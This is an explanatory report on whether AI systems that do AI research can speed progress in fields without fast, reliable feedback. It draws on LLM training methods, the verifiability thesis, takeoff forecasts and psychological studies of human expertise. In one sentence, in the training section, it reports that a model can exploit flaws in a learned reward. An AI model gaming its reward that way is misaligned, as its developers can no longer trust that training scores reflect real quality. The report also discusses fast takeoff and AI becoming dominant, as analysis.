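# Can automated AI research speed up progress in fields without fast, reliable feedback?

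## What exactly is being asked?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI, including by writing code, running experiments and choosing what to study. Companies that build the most advanced models already use them to help build the next ones. Some forecasters expect the resulting acceleration to compound, while others expect progress to slow wherever AI systems lack feedback, which is information about how good a judgement or action turned out to be.

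Some fields offer much more feedback than others. A programmer who runs a test learns within seconds whether the code works, while a philosopher who publishes an argument may never learn whether it is sound. This report calls a task checkable ("verifiable" in the technical literature) if people can score its results quickly, reliably and with little effort. A task is hard to check if people can score its results only late, rarely, unreliably or by disputed standards. The question is whether AI systems that do AI research can bring fast progress on hard-to-check tasks too, or mainly on checkable ones.

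### Where a model's abilities come from

Current language models get their abilities from a sequence of training stages, and the stages draw their feedback from different places.

Pretraining comes first. The model works through a very large body of text and, at each position, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The text already contains the right answer, so the model gets immediate feedback trillions of times without anyone having to grade its predictions. Developers track pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) documents this process for six openly published models, the largest of which trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual writing. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge, but the resulting model only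 continues text. If a user types "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model to imitate sample answers to questions.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts from a model that can already answer questions. The model attempts each of many problems several times, an automatic checker marks every attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times over the same problems. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of the prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. For code, the checker runs the model's program on inputs with known correct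 outputs. RLVR needs feedback after every attempt, so a checker that took a week per answer would make it impractical. Checkers can also be used outside mathematics and code. For example, the K2 Team used them to train its largest model on search, tool use and knowledge work.

A checker helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. When all attempts at a problem fail, or all pass, there is no way to tell which attempts were better. Many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect with a toy task in which a model had to produce one exact film quotation and was rewarded only for the complete phrase. A model that already produced the phrase about 3.5% of the time learned it after some 40 training steps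 without progress, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. This limit applies only to all-or-nothing rewards, because the paper also reports that a model given accurate partial credit for near misses can learn behaviour that it almost never showed at the start.

For a poem, no program can return the mark. In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two competent poems, with no fact that made either one correct. Developers handle such requests with a reward model, a second model that learns from human preferences to score answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns a score r for each answer so that

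P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

If the scores are equal, people are equally likely to choose A or B, and if A scores one point higher, they choose A about 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the main model to raise its score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Human raters make their comparisons before this training begins (on 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model), and during training the reward model scores every attempt in their place.

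That makes it a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly, and proxies can mislead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns that a model can find flaws in a learned reward and advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever they can. A further problem in hard-to-check fields is that raters usually report which answer they prefer when they read it, not how the advice, plan or theory in it later turned out.

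### The verifiability thesis

Two short essays turned these facts about training into a general claim about which tasks AI will master. In the earlier one, the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the ease of training AI on a task rises in proportion to how verifiable the task is, and predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei broke verifiability into five properties:

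- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- solutions can be ranked by degree, beyond a bare pass or fail.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. This supports the half of the law about checkable tasks. It is much weaker evidence about other tasks because, as Wei also notes, tests without those properties are unlikely to become popular, so few of the benchmarks test AI on such tasks.

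Andrej Karpathy's essay *Verifiability*, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, compares AI with earlier computing. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could write down the rules for it. With neural networks, Karpathy argues, the best predictor is whether the system can practise. Practice requires an environment that can be reset, allows a great many attempts and rewards each one automatically. Progress is therefore "jagged", with faster gains in mathematics, code and puzzle-like tasks that have a right answer than in creative work, strategic work and tasks that mix real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

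In Karpathy's version, a model may still improve at tasks that fail the test, either through carry-over (the spread of ability from one kind of task to another) or through "weaker means like imitation". The size of carry-over is an empirical question, and neither essay measures it.

### How feedback fails

A software test has nearly every property on Wei's list. It runs in seconds, costs almost nothing, gives the same result each time, and applies a standard the programmers have already agreed on. Feedback on other tasks falls short of this in at least four ways.

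Feedback can come late. Wei gives the example of a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to establish whether the diet benefits people in general.

Feedback can be rare or take a lot of computing power to get. Pretraining uses most of the computing power that goes into a model, so a developer cannot compare a hundred recipes by training a full-sized model on each. The K2 Team made its main choices beforehand, using small experiments and predictions of how each mix of data would score at full scale. The team got very little feedback on its largest decisions, even though the model got feedback on every token. Positive feedback can also be rare on tasks that can be checked automatically. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, observes that automatic checkers give cleaner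 signals than human raters but may almost never give positive ones on difficult problems.

Feedback can be noisy. Human ratings of chatbot answers arrive quickly and in large numbers. But raters disagree with one another, and a rater's preferences can shift over a long session, so a single rating is weak evidence of an answer's quality.

People may also disagree about what a good result is. Philosophers can debate an argument about free will for a century without settling whether it succeeded. Waiting longer wouldn't help, because they also disagree about the standard for success.

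These failures often occur together, but they call for different remedies. If feedback is expensive, more money buys more of it. Averaging over many raters reduces random noise, but not any bias they share. If feedback is slow, it still arrives eventually, so researchers can look for early signs that predict it. None of these remedies helps much when the standard itself is in dispute. Anyone who claims that AI can "get around" missing feedback needs to specify which failure they mean.

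### What a takeoff forecast is about

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. The report uses "automated" broadly, for any use of AI that speeds up AI research, up to the point where AI systems drive the whole process. It roughly divides the work into engineering and scientific tasks. Engineering tasks include writing code, finding bugs and keeping experiments running. Scientific tasks include forming hypotheses, interpreting surprises and deciding which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Scientific tasks require research taste, the skill of choosing questions and experiments and of telling which results matter. Much of this work is harder to check than code, so AI research itself includes both work that is easy to check and work that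 is hard to check.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond human ability. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts three possibilities. With no takeoff, past progress in AI does not speed up later progress. In a slow takeoff, early systems help researchers a little, later ones help more, and the pace climbs gradually. In a fast takeoff, the change is sudden. Writers on this subject call this a "feedback loop" because better AI does more AI research, which produces better AI. The loop can run quickly or slowly depending on how much feedback researchers get in the other sense of the word, verdicts on their work. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* says that every such loop has a time lag, shortest for software and probably longest for chip production.

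Forecasts of takeoff can concern different things, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes forecasting different quantities.

Faster progress could mean three things. The first is that AI research improves methods more quickly, measured for instance by how much less computing power a developer needs to reach the same pretraining loss. The second is that the resulting systems do more kinds of work well. The third is a faster effect on the world, in medicine, manufacturing, politics or economic output. Some forecasters define takeoff by economic output, and call it slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any single year.

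The three don't necessarily go together. Some participants in the workshop thought it obvious that an AI able to automate AI research could do most other things. Others expected that each new field would need its own costly collection of data. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to sample efficiency (how much a system learns from a limited supply of data) and partly to serial experimentation, the need in many fields to see the result of one trial before designing the next. On the more cautious view, a company could automate its own research completely and still wait a long time for its systems to change much outside the company.

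### The argument for a stall

The case that missing feedback will hold AI back runs as follows.

1. People develop real expertise only where their surroundings offer reliable cues and prompt, clear feedback.
2. Machines also learn from feedback.
3. Automating AI research adds researchers, but it does not add verdicts from the world.
4. Gains therefore cluster in checkable fields.
5. Takeoff is therefore slower, or more uneven across fields, than it would be if feedback were plentiful everywhere.

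"Stall" is a strong word for this conclusion, since progress could still continue in every field, at different speeds. Each step also depends on a premise that could be false.

The claim about people rests on psychological studies of particular professions and on the assumption that their findings hold for expertise in general. Applying it to machines requires the further assumption that a machine needs feedback on the very task it is to master. But pretraining already gives a model the written record of what people learned from their successes and failures, and skills trained on other tasks may transfer too. Lambert reports that gains from RLVR extend to questions, and to some domains, that were not in the training data. Since this covers only some domains, it is still largely an open question whether a model needs feedback on the task itself.

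In one sense, automation adds no verdicts, since a million additional researchers cannot make a five-year trial finish sooner. But the step depends on the stronger premise that research effort cannot create new ways of checking or learn more from existing ones. Wei gives reasons to doubt that premise. Someone who first writes an answer key or a thorough set of tests turns a slow check into a fast one, and AI systems can do some of that preparatory work. One employee of a leading AI company told the workshop that they had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, far more than one person could have built. It is much less clear whether anyone can build such environments for strategy or philosophy.

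Feedback may not be the reason gains have clustered in coding. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* attributes coding's visible lead to the industry's choice to concentrate on automating engineering. If that is the cause, other fields should catch up once companies invest in them, whereas if feedback is the cause, the same investment should produce less progress there. Rapid progress in coding is consistent with both explanations, because coding has had both the attention and the feedback. It also doesn't show how far automation will go. Toner and colleagues note that sceptics can argue that the tasks automated so far are unusually easy to describe and assess, and that rapid progress is only bringing the next obstacle closer.

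The final step, from uneven gains to a slower takeoff, holds for the pace of AI research only if that research depends heavily on work that stays hard to check. If such work takes up a tenth of a project's time and nothing speeds it up, then finishing everything else instantly would make the project only ten times faster. If nearly all AI research turns out to be checkable, its pace could rise steeply while medicine and public policy lagged behind, and takeoff would then be uneven but not slow.

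## Which professions develop real expertise, and why?

The argument for a stall starts from the claim that human expertise depends on reliable cues and good feedback. Psychologists reached this conclusion by comparing professions. For example, years of work make weather forecasters very accurate but seem to improve the accuracy of stockbrokers and clinical psychologists only a little.

### Two lists of professions

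Around 1990, researchers disagreed about how good experts are. Those who studied judgement and decision-making had mostly found that experts made flawed decisions, while cognitive scientists had found that experts outdid novices in nearly every aspect of thinking. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) proposed that each group was right about the experts it had studied. Decision researchers had mainly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, whereas cognitive scientists had mainly studied experts in fields such as physics, where the material doesn't change while the expert studies it. On Shanteau's theory, competence requires a suitable task as well as knowledge, suitable psychological traits, thinking skills and good decision strategies. Earlier researchers had neglected the role of the task.

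Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform, and *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reproduces the list. The good performers are weather forecasters, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. The poor performers are clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, astrologers, student admissions officers, court judges, behavioural researchers, counsellors, personnel selectors, parole officers, lie-detector examiners, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers.

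Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some parts of their jobs well and others badly. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and believe it is the rule. An auditor may be good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

The lists summarise agreement in the existing literature, where researchers used different standards for different professions. Livestock judges and court judges, for example, never took a common test. Kahneman and Klein explain that researchers who admire experts usually compare them with their colleagues, while sceptics compare them with a formula that makes the best use of the available information. An experienced clinician could outperform a beginner and still do worse than the formula. Some of the gap between the two lists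 may therefore come from how researchers measured performance.

Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated the lists. Experts tended to do well when they judged things rather than behaviour, when what they judged stayed the same, and when similar, fairly predictable problems kept coming up. They also did better where they got feedback, could break problems into parts and analyse them objectively, had formal aids, agreed about what they were looking at, and worked among people who accepted that some errors would happen. Weather forecasters and intelligence analysts differ on most of these points.

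| Feature | Weather forecaster | Intelligence analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A physical process | The behaviour of people and governments |
| Task | The same kind of forecast every day | Often a question that nobody has asked before |
| Evidence | The same measurements each time, such as air pressure and wind | Different clues each time |
| Tools | Formal models and long records | Few formal aids |
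| Standard | Whether it rained | Often a matter of opinion |
| Feedback | Within a day, for a next-day forecast | Late, unclear or absent |

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, cite 1977 research in which it rained on 90% of the occasions when weather forecasters had put the chance of rain at 90%. By comparison, people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time.

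Weather forecasters and analysts differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which feature matters most. Forecasters manage without at least one of the features on the list, since weather is hardly static. Johnston argues in *Reducing Analytic Error* that analysts' years of specialising in particular topics and regions make their forecasts unreliable, which is another possible cause.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

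Kahneman and Klein came to the subject from opposing traditions. Klein's, called naturalistic decision making, studies experienced professionals at work. In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues studied fire crew commanders. They found that a commander usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and then used it, adjusted it or moved on to the next, rather than choosing between two options as the researchers had expected. Others in this tradition studied nurses in neonatal intensive care units, who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. Detailed interviews about particular cases revealed the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

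Kahneman helped found the "heuristics and biases" tradition of research into systematic errors in judgement. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure of how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but his confidence persisted.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but found that they agreed on most questions. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." On this account, a cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. If that is right, an expert's intuition depends on what cues the situation offers and on whether the expert has learned them.

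The first condition for real expertise is a high-validity environment, which is one with valid cues, or observable signs that reliably go with later outcomes. An early sign that a burning building is about to collapse is a valid cue. Experts can use a cue without being able to name it, just as a child can recognise a dog without being able to say how. There are few valid cues for predicting share prices, because if public information showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price.

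The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which requires long practice with rapid, clear feedback. People can lack this opportunity even in a setting that follows regular laws. Firefighters who enter a burning skyscraper with unexpected structural damage may never have had a chance to learn how fire behaves in such a building.

High validity is compatible with a lot of luck. A poker player can make the right bet and lose to an unlikely card, but the odds stay the same from one game to the next, so good bets reliably improve a player's chances. Someone who makes a thousand even-money bets, each with a 60% chance of winning, is almost certain to finish ahead. But luck slows learning, because any single result is weak evidence of whether the bet was good.

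On this account, confidence is a poor guide to skill because people cannot tell where their intuitions come from, and a guess can feel just like an expert's recognition. How sure people feel depends largely on whether the information they have is consistent, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make them very sure. Fractionated expertise makes confidence even less reliable. A financial analyst who is good at judging a company's commercial prospects may feel just as sure about whether its shares are underpriced, despite having no skill at judging that. Weather forecasters' confidence deserves more trust, because years of feedback have taught them how often they are right.

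### Kind and wicked environments

People can learn the wrong lesson even from quick, plentiful feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate, plentiful and linked to the right judgement or action, and "wicked" if its feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His main example is a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was known for diagnosing typhoid very early. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing between patients, and the diagnoses kept proving right because the examinations spread the disease.

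Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the distinction more exact by comparing the cases from which a person learns with the cases that the person must later judge. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. In one of their examples, a manager hires only job applicants who score above a cutoff on a test, and so never finds out how the others would have performed. If the new employees also get excellent mentors, they will do well partly for that reason, and the test will seem better than it is. The pool of applicants may also change without the manager noticing.

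More cases reduce random error but may not correct a systematic mismatch between the cases people learn from and the cases they make predictions about. A manager who hires a thousand high scorers still knows nothing about low scorers, and may become more confident in a mistaken conclusion. Hogarth and colleagues also point out that with enough random error, people in a kind environment, where the cases do match, may predict less well than people in some wicked environments, where they don't.

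### Experts against formulas

One way to measure expert judgement is to compare experts' predictions with those of a formula. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons, mostly involving clinical psychologists. The predicted outcomes ranged from success at school to violent behaviour. Simple statistical formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

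*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined a much larger set of studies of human health and behaviour, with outcomes including throat infections, college grades, job turnover and suicide attempts. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas did better in 63 of the 136 studies, experts did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. The formulas' advantage was about the same however much experience the experts had. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they also had interview material.

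The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, helps to explain why a simple formula can win. It divides an expert's accuracy into parts. In its simplest form,

accuracy = R_e × G × R_s.

Accuracy here is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the real outcomes. R_e is how well the best weighted sum of the available cues predicts the outcome. G is how closely the expert's own weighting of the cues matches the best one, and R_s is how consistently the expert applies that weighting. If R_e is 0.6, G is 0.9 and R_s is 0.7, the expert's accuracy is about 0.38. With the same knowledge and perfect consistency, it would be 0.54. Perfect knowledge as well would raise it only to 0.6.

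In 1970 Goldberg showed how much consistency matters. He asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. The scores came from 861 patients whom others had diagnosed independently. He then built a formula for each clinician that copied how they weighted the scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas contained no medical knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they always gave the same answer to the same scores.

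Kahneman and Klein reject the idea that such results show experts to be inept. Most of the cues were weak, and people have trouble finding weak cues and using them consistently. The studies did not find cases where clinicians missed a strong cue that the formula used. The formulas were also often wrong, though less often than the clinicians. Poor feedback could explain why someone gives a cue the wrong weight, but it less obviously explains why they weight the same cue differently from one day to the next.

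### Experts on politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years studying how well experts forecast political and economic events. The experts gave a probability to each possible outcome, and Tetlock compared their answers with what happened. According to the course notes *Expert Political judgment*, they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field, but did barely better than someone who gave each of three outcomes a 33% chance. They beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but experts with more experience did no better than those with less.

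Kahneman and Klein put the result more starkly, saying that the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. The two accounts are compatible, since a student may follow the news less closely than a regular newspaper reader. Together, they suggest that general knowledge of current affairs helps a little and specialist knowledge adds almost nothing.

Kahneman and Klein conclude from this failure that the task is "simply impossible", because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. They ask how anyone could have foreseen the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their conclusion goes further than Tetlock's evidence, which could also be explained by experts rarely finding out clearly whether their long-term forecasts were right. Even if long-term forecasting is impossible, the limit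 depends on how far ahead people look, since some amateurs later did well in tournaments on events a few months away.

### How much practice explains

If experts learn from regularities, practice should make more difference in more predictable activities. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested this by combining 88 studies with a total of 11,135 participants. Each study compared people's performance with how much deliberate practice they had done, meaning structured activity designed to improve performance.

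| Predictability of the activity | Example | Correlation between practice and performance | Share of differences in performance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Running | 0.49 | 24% |
| Medium | Fencing | 0.35 | 12% |
| Low | Handling an emergency in an aircraft | 0.21 | 4% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Practice explained 26% of the differences in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. These percentages are approximate, because Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2018) later published a correction, and later work gives the overall figure as 14% instead of the original 12%.

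The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not compare good feedback with bad. They counted an activity as predictable if the surroundings changed little while a person planned and acted, and if few actions were possible. Running on a track is predictable in that sense, which has little to do with whether cues predict a later outcome. The figure for professions comes from only seven results covering 321 people, far too few to show that practice is useless at work. Relying on memory is another problem, since practice explained 20% of the differences in performance when people recalled their past practice in an interview, but only 5% when someone or a computer had kept a log. People who improve quickly may also practise more because they are improving, which would make practice seem more effective than it is.

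Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, describes a 1989 review by Garb of more than fifty comparisons between clinical psychologists and novices. Training made people's judgements more accurate, but experience made almost no difference, and graduate students did as well as psychologists who had practised for years. The review covers judgements about patients, not whether patients recover better as their psychotherapist gains experience.

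### An unpredictable world or poor feedback?

Experts may fail because the available cues do not predict the outcome, or because nobody tells them which cues do. Larrick and Feiler treat these as separate limits. Better feedback can fix only the second limit.

| Task | Do the available cues predict the outcome? | What feedback do people get? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tomorrow's rain | Yes | Clear, within a day |
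| Picking shares that will beat the market | Hardly at all | Clear and frequent |
| Forecasting politics years ahead | Probably very little | Late and ambiguous |
| Choosing whom to hire | Partly | Only about the people hired |
| Diagnosing mental illness | Partly | Often no certain answer |

Stock picking shows most clearly that feedback is not enough to develop expertise. Investors can check prices every day, and it is fairly clear who made money. Yet people who beat the market over a short period cannot reliably repeat it, because price changes are close to random. A stock picker may still be good at estimating what a company is worth, because earnings, growth and competition are useful cues.

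Competition can make real expertise hard to see. Larrick and Feiler give the example of American football teams choosing among college players. Scouts judge talent better than novices do, but no team reliably chooses better than the others, because every team has invested heavily in the same skill. Someone who looked only at which team drafted best each year might wrongly conclude that scouts know nothing.

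Hiring well is hard to learn, in large part because managers see only how the people they chose turned out. Some useful information is available, since formulas have predicted job turnover better than people have. *Expertise*, another chapter of the course notes on Tetlock's study, describes much the same limit on feedback for admissions officers, and adds that judges get no rapid feedback on their parole decisions.

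Clinical diagnosis seems to be limited by both poor feedback and the information available. Psychologists may never learn whether a patient had the suspected condition, which makes it hard for them to improve. Bolger also points out that formulas often beat clinicians by only a small margin, which suggests that even a perfect judge could not do much better with the same information.

Comparing experts with a formula can therefore help tell the two limits apart. If a formula predicts well where experts fail, the outcome is predictable enough, and the problem is what the experts have learned or how consistently they apply it. If the formula fails too, the cause is less clear, because building a formula also depends on past cases. According to Kahneman and Klein, it requires a body of similar cases, an outcome that can be measured reliably, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Long-term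 politics offers little of this, and the lack of clear past cases keeps experts from learning and researchers from finding out how predictable politics is.

### Is feedback the cause?

Shanteau's lists cannot show that feedback produces skill, because professions with feedback also tend to have predictable problems and objective standards. Some of these other features may also result from expertise. Meteorologists have good models and agree on what their measurements mean partly because earlier meteorologists worked out how weather behaves.

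Comparing tasks within one profession helps because the people and their training stay the same. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters are better at routine forecasts of temperature and rain than at predicting hail. That fits the theory, because forecasters get less practice with rare events. But hail may also be harder to predict, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

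Experiments can isolate the effect of feedback. Hogarth and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Hogarth and Soyer gave participants probability problems that people typically get wrong and let them watch simulated outcomes one after another. The participants' answers became quite accurate. Larrick and Feiler report a 2013 experiment in which people estimated demand for a product from past sales. When the product sold out, they learned that demand had exceeded the stock, but not by how much. They came to underestimate average demand, even with training in the basic principles and a financial incentive to be accurate.

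These experiments are good evidence that the quality of feedback affects judgement, but weaker evidence about professional expertise, which takes years to develop. It would be far harder to run an experiment that gave some court judges a decade of clear feedback and others none.

Good feedback also sometimes fails to produce skill. *Expertise* describes a 1991 experiment by Ball and colleagues in which 72 business students each made 20 offers for a company of unknown value. In the standard version of this problem, the seller knows the value and accepts any offer that at least matches it, and the company is worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller. If the seller accepts $60, the company is worth between $0 and $60 to the seller, or $30 on average, and so $45 on average to the buyer. Every offer above zero loses money on average, so the best offer is $0. The students saw the result of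 each offer, yet only 5 of the 72 worked this out.

This case is weaker evidence against Kahneman and Klein's theory than the course notes suggest. The notes present it as one where expertise failed to develop even though the conditions for it were met, but about a third of accepted offers make a profit by luck, and 20 noisy trials are hardly the prolonged practice that the theory requires.

Two other exceptions are harder to explain. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn, but for a long time they gave too much weight to a player's appearance and too little to more useful signs. Soil judges are on the list of good performers, and their work is easy to check with laboratory analysis. Yet Bolger cites a 1984 experiment, co-authored by Shanteau, in which expert soil judges considered irrelevant materials. Bolger suggests they did so out of habit, because those materials matter in other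 routine tasks. People may need to seek feedback and be willing to change their methods when they get it.

Conversely, some people become skilled without much feedback of their own. Bolger notes that life insurers usually learn whether a decision was sound only many years later, when a claim arrives, yet insurance analysts are on the list of good performers. This is probably because insurers can consult records of thousands of earlier customers. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning. It also lets people learn which mushrooms are poisonous without trying them, and medical students study the results of thousands of past cases before they treat anyone. The interviews with nurses led to a training programme that taught newcomers the early signs of infection. Collective learning may also explain why training helped Garb's clinicians when experience didn't.

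Collective learning weakens the claim that every expert needs prompt feedback, but it still depends on some feedback. People learned that a mushroom was poisonous because someone ate it and others connected the meal with the illness. Students still need practice applying what they read, with a teacher to correct them. If nobody tests the shared knowledge properly, a whole profession can pass on its mistakes, as doctors did for centuries when they taught bloodletting as a treatment for disease.

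## Do the limits on human experts apply to machines?

An AI system can train on millions of past cases, far more than anyone could study, so slow feedback might not limit machines even where it limits people.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016, revised 2017), Kaj Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute, used studies of human expertise to examine how far and how fast AI could surpass people. The paper predates today's language models, but its main claims can now be partly tested.

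### The case that uncertainty limits intelligence

Sotala was answering writers who thought that an unpredictable world limits what any mind can achieve. Sotala's 2016 draft quotes one of them, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that small errors in a model grow as it forecasts further ahead, until they swamp the forecast. Lawrence argues that more computing power doesn't help past that point, and that extending the forecast's range becomes exponentially harder.

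If, for example, any error in measuring today's weather doubled every day, halving the error would extend useful forecasts by one day, and making it a thousand times smaller would extend them by only about ten. On this view, extra intelligence helps little beyond a certain level, because a mind that cannot foresee the results of its actions cannot choose well among them.

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that people are already close to them.

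### Why people may be far from the limit

Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from few observations, which actions will work best. Human experts do this with mental representations, which are structures in memory that they use to interpret a situation, predict what will happen next and recall what usually works. In one of Klein's cases, a fire lieutenant led a crew into a house to put out a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for a small fire, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant sensed something was wrong and ordered everyone out, just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement nobody had known about. The lieutenant attributed the decision to extrasensory perception. On Sotala's account, the scene did not match a stored representation of kitchen fires.

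Machine learning systems also build internal models from regularities in data, so Sotala expects them to need valid cues and feedback too. But they might learn much more than people do from the same environment.

One limit on human experts is the size of the simulations they can run. Klein estimated that people's mental simulations hold about three causes and six steps, probably because of limits on working memory, whereas computer models can handle thousands of variables. Even a small increase in size may help. When Poland moved to a market economy, a professor who considered inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange predicted the results fairly well. Less skilled experts named only the first two and relied mostly on their political leanings.

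Another is that the validity of an environment depends partly on the observer. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed theories they could use to decide what to measure. A system that can analyse more data might find useful cues in a field where people find none. Sotala's example is individual behaviour. By 2015, software using only the Facebook pages people liked could describe their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends could.

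Sotala also points out that biological constraints, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy a brain consumes, limit human intelligence. These constraints have nothing to do with how useful further intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if they had stopped human evolution at exactly the level where more intelligence no longer helps.

This argument works better for intelligence in general than for any particular task. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time on average, so a child is already as good at it as anyone could be. People might be just as close to the limit in some professions, so the gap between human performance and the limit has to be measured separately for each field.

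Another critic, Bill Hibbard, argued that AI would have to learn slowly because knowledge requires interaction with the world. Sotala replies that records can provide feedback too. Serious chess players spend more time studying published games than playing, guessing a grandmaster's next move, looking it up, and working out what they missed. An AI system could do the same with recorded conversations, scientific papers and discussion forums, and pretraining now works in a very similar way.

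Sotala concedes that chess is a special case, because a computer can simulate it perfectly and so create its own feedback. A simulation of people is only as good as the system's existing understanding of people, and physics would probably need new experiments. In a footnote, Sotala adds that the AI methods of the time could basically master only fields with clear, objective standards. Wei and Karpathy later made a similar observation.

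The 2016 draft of the paper concludes that AI systems might plausibly become dominant within days or weeks, largely because Sotala could find no firm lower limit on the time required. That is weak support for such a short timescale. The published version drops the claim and concludes only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, and that the speed would depend on advances in algorithms and hardware.

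### How many cases does it take to learn a cue?

How much a large set of records helps depends on how strong the cues are. Suppose that someone wants to know whether a company's cash reserves predict the success of its next big project. If the true correlation between the two is r, the number of cases needed to detect it is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))² + 3.

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5% when there is no correlation, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Arctanh puts correlations on a scale where random error is about the same size for all of them. It hardly changes r for weak cues, so a cue one third as strong needs about nine times as many cases.

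The table compares a weather forecaster, who gets one verdict a day, with a corporate strategist, who gets four a year.

| Correlation between cue and outcome | Cases needed | Forecaster | Strategist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 1 month | 7 years |
| 0.3 | 85 | 12 weeks | 21 years |
| 0.1 | 782 | 2 years | 196 years |

The strategist could learn a strong cue early in a career and a moderate one by the end, but could never learn a weak one. A system with records of 10,000 cases could detect all three immediately, along with cues as weak as 0.03. 2,500 strategists would need a year to produce that many cases.

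These figures overstate how well people learn from cases, because they assume that people remember every case accurately and weigh them all equally. They also assume that the learner tests a single cue chosen in advance. A system that tested 1,000 worthless cues would find about 50 that seemed good by chance. To keep the risk of even one such false finding at 5%, it would need about 2,400 cases to detect a real correlation of 0.1. The strategist would need 600 years to see that many cases, but the 10,000 records would still be more than enough.

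### What pooling cannot fix

Pooling cases doesn't shorten the time it takes to find out whether a new strategy works. Old records already contain outcomes, but only for strategies that someone has tried.

Conditions may also change. If a market changes character every ten years, a strategist sees 40 cases before the lessons go out of date, which is enough to learn only cues with a correlation of about 0.43 or more. Pooling the cases of 2,500 strategists from the same year solves this problem, but pooling a century of records from one industry may not, because the same cue could have predicted different outcomes in different decades.

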